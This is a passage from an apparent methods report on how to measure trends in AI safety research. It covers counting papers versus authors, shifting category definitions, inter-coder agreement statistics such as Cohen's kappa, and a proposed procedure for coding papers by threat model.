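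The answer also depends on whether researchers count papers or people. Only 9.5% of the papers Roytburg and Miller studied matched keywords from both safety and ethics, but 18.3% of authors did. An author needs only one paper from each side to count as mixed, so prolific authors are more likely to be counted that way. Similarly, counting everyone who has ever written on multi-agent risk would make the topic look larger than counting papers would. Funding is even harder to divide by topic because so many grants cover general costs.

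### Old work and new categories

Tracking research over time requires consistent categories, but categories made in 2026 may not suit papers from 2019. *Whose Safety?* counts research on attacks as safety work if the target is a language model or an agent, and as reliability work if it is a narrow vision model. Most early attacks in this literature targeted image classifiers, so much the same kind of research by one person could count as reliability work in 2020 and safety work in 2025.

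This rule probably helps explain a disagreement about the early years. According to the tracker's compilers, adversarial robustness was the largest safety subdomain from 2020 to 2022. In *Whose Safety?*, interpretability and related work made up 55.9% of safety papers in 2020, although there were only 34 safety papers that year. Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% in 2020 to 60% in 2025. If robustness counts as misuse research, attention to misuse could start high in one dataset and low in the other.

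Keeping each year's original categories instead creates a different problem, because a rise can come from new headings alone, as it could in the Shallow reviews. Recoding every year with one current codebook is better, provided the codebook describes old work in terms its authors would have recognised. A 2019 paper on social dilemmas between learning agents may never mention safety, so a coder who requires that word would exclude it and date the start of multi-agent safety research to when people began using the phrase.

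### Do coders agree?

If two people apply a codebook separately and get different answers, the resulting share partly reflects who did the coding. Simple agreement, the percentage of items on which they give the same label, is misleading for rare categories. Two coders who almost always answer "no" will agree on nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

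Suppose two people each label 20 of 1,000 papers as multi-agent, but only 10 papers are on both lists. They agree on those 10 and on the 970 that neither chose, so observed agreement is 98% even though half of each list is missing from the other. By chance, they would both say "yes" to 0.04% of papers (0.02 × 0.02) and both say "no" to 96.04% (0.98 × 0.98), for a total of 96.08%. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49. On a common scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial.

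No one appears to have published figures, for any dataset in this report, on how often coders agree about which papers address multi-agent, misuse or structural risk. The tracker has no agreement figures of any kind, and neither Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers nor Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's set of risk labels was independently coded a second time.

The closest figures come from *Whose Safety?*, which compares how two language models classified papers. The models agreed on 98% of decisions about whether a paper concerned safety or ethics (kappa 0.89). They agreed on 85% of decisions about whether that concern was central enough to keep the paper in the study, but kappa was only 0.46. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when most answers are the same, and Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by this, was 0.79. The models also agreed well on which broad group of subdomains a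 paper belonged to (kappa 0.83), but one group combines multi-agent safety with scalable oversight, so they would count as agreeing even if they disagreed about which of the two a paper addressed.

A human check of the models' disagreements found that the study had wrongly kept some game theory papers as ethics research. Fairness was only a motivating example in these papers, but their method had led the model to misclassify their aim.

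Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between two human coders on whether papers belonged in their study, next to the number 111. Since 111 is 92.5% of the 120 papers coded, the figure appears to be the share of papers on which the coders agreed, mislabeled as kappa. If both coders kept about 54% of the papers, as the language model did across the whole pool, kappa would be about 0.85. That is still high, but it measures agreement on whether a paper is about safety or ethics, which is easier to judge than which threat model it addresses.

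Agreement also depends on whether the second coder works blind. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored some of the papers in their sample on how far each engaged with the other field and integrated the two, then compared their scores with a language model's. The kappas were initially 0.48 and 0.38. Where the scores differed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores when convinced, which raised the kappas to 0.68 and 0.62. Some of those changes may have been corrections, but the second pair of kappas partly measures how persuasive the model's reasons were.

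A study of other material gives some idea of which classification rule people could apply consistently. For *ATBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems diagnose unsafe behaviour, three graduate students labelled 50 records of AI agents behaving dangerously. Agreement averaged 84.7% on both where the risk came from and what real-world harm it could do, but 67.3% on how the agent had failed. If research papers resemble these records, classifying them by harm should be more reliable than classifying them by mechanism. Papers may differ, though, because they often leave the danger unstated, whereas an agent's record shows what went wrong.

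Some categories are also harder to classify consistently than others. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) compares an algorithm's sorting of chat transcripts with tags from crowd workers. Agreement was excellent for malicious uses but poor for misinformation and for harms from the interaction between people and chatbots, so the researchers dropped the last two from the rest of their analysis. That is a reasonable way to keep a result reliable, but it would be a mistake in a count of safety research, because structural risk has vague boundaries. A study that kept only the categories on which coders agreed might exclude structural risk and then wrongly report that nobody works on it.

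### Has anyone sorted the field by threat model?

According to an accompanying note, the categories in the 2025 taxonomy follow "research areas, not threat models". It has eight headings and 31 subheadings, one of which is multi-agent alignment. Jailbreaks and data poisoning appear under security, and there is no heading for misuse. The long-term impact of AI on society comes last and gets only brief coverage because the compiler thought the topic less associated with safety. A reader turned the list into a spreadsheet and invited others to fill in whether and how each topic helps to reduce catastrophic risks. The answers would roughly sort the topics by threat model, but not the individual papers.

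Other attempts have similar limits. Google DeepMind's 2025 research plan is organised by type of risk but doesn't count the literature, and the Shallow review's website matches agendas only to alignment problems. Arb Research has published the data behind the review, so someone could recode it by threat model. But the reviewers acknowledge that they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", the sort on which people can already write papers. Structural risks are often not of that sort, so the recoded data would have the same bias.

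### A procedure for a defensible series

A better series would start with a published codebook that keeps the four rules apart. For each paper, coders would record the stated threat model, the method, the harms the work could plausibly reduce, and how many AI systems and human stakeholders the problem involves; the venue is already known. *Whose Safety?* guarded against guesswork by requiring its model to copy out the phrase in the abstract that showed how a paper dealt with race before coding it. Coders could do the same for the threat model, and choose "none stated" if they found no such phrase.

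Each paper would get every risk label that applies, plus one main label. The researchers could then publish full counts, split counts and single-label counts from the same data, and readers could see how much any result depends on the counting method.

Two people should code the papers separately, without seeing each other's labels or a language model's. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh shuffled the papers, shuffled the list of categories for each paper, and showed coders only titles and abstracts. Hiding the year and venue as well would stop coders from expecting more multi-agent work in recent papers. The researchers should set a minimum level of agreement in advance, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* did. They should also report the full table of agreements and disagreements for each risk, since kappa alone is hard to interpret for risks that few papers address. Volunteers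 can do the coding. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), 16 volunteers coded reports on AI systems, and two people separately coded a sample of 390 judgements, agreeing exactly on 85.4%. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for changing pairs of coders, was 0.75 for one set of reports and 0.83 for the other.

Reading all 2,328 of the tracker's safety papers at three minutes each would take each coder about 116 hours. A random sample would be quicker but too imprecise for a rare topic. If 8 of 400 papers concerned multi-agent risk, the 95% confidence interval would run from 1.0% to 3.9%, too wide to reliably detect a doubling. It would be better to read every paper picked out by a language model or a search for words such as "collusion" and "negotiation", then read a random sample of the others to estimate how many relevant papers were missed. *Whose Safety?*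 used a similar design to check its labels on race. If a sample of 300 of the others contained no multi-agent work, the researchers could be fairly confident that they had missed no more than 1% of the papers left out, or about 23. For the 53,466 papers outside safety, the same result could still leave more than 500 relevant papers undetected, so the count would depend mainly on how well the search terms worked.

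The same classification rule must apply to every year. If the researchers changed the codebook, they would have to recode the old papers too, mixing papers from different years so that a gradual change in the coders' habits doesn't look like a trend. Forum posts, grants and company reports would each need a separate series, because in a combined series a change in where people publish could look like a change in what they study. The researchers would have to group the tracker's few safety papers from before 2023 into a single baseline.
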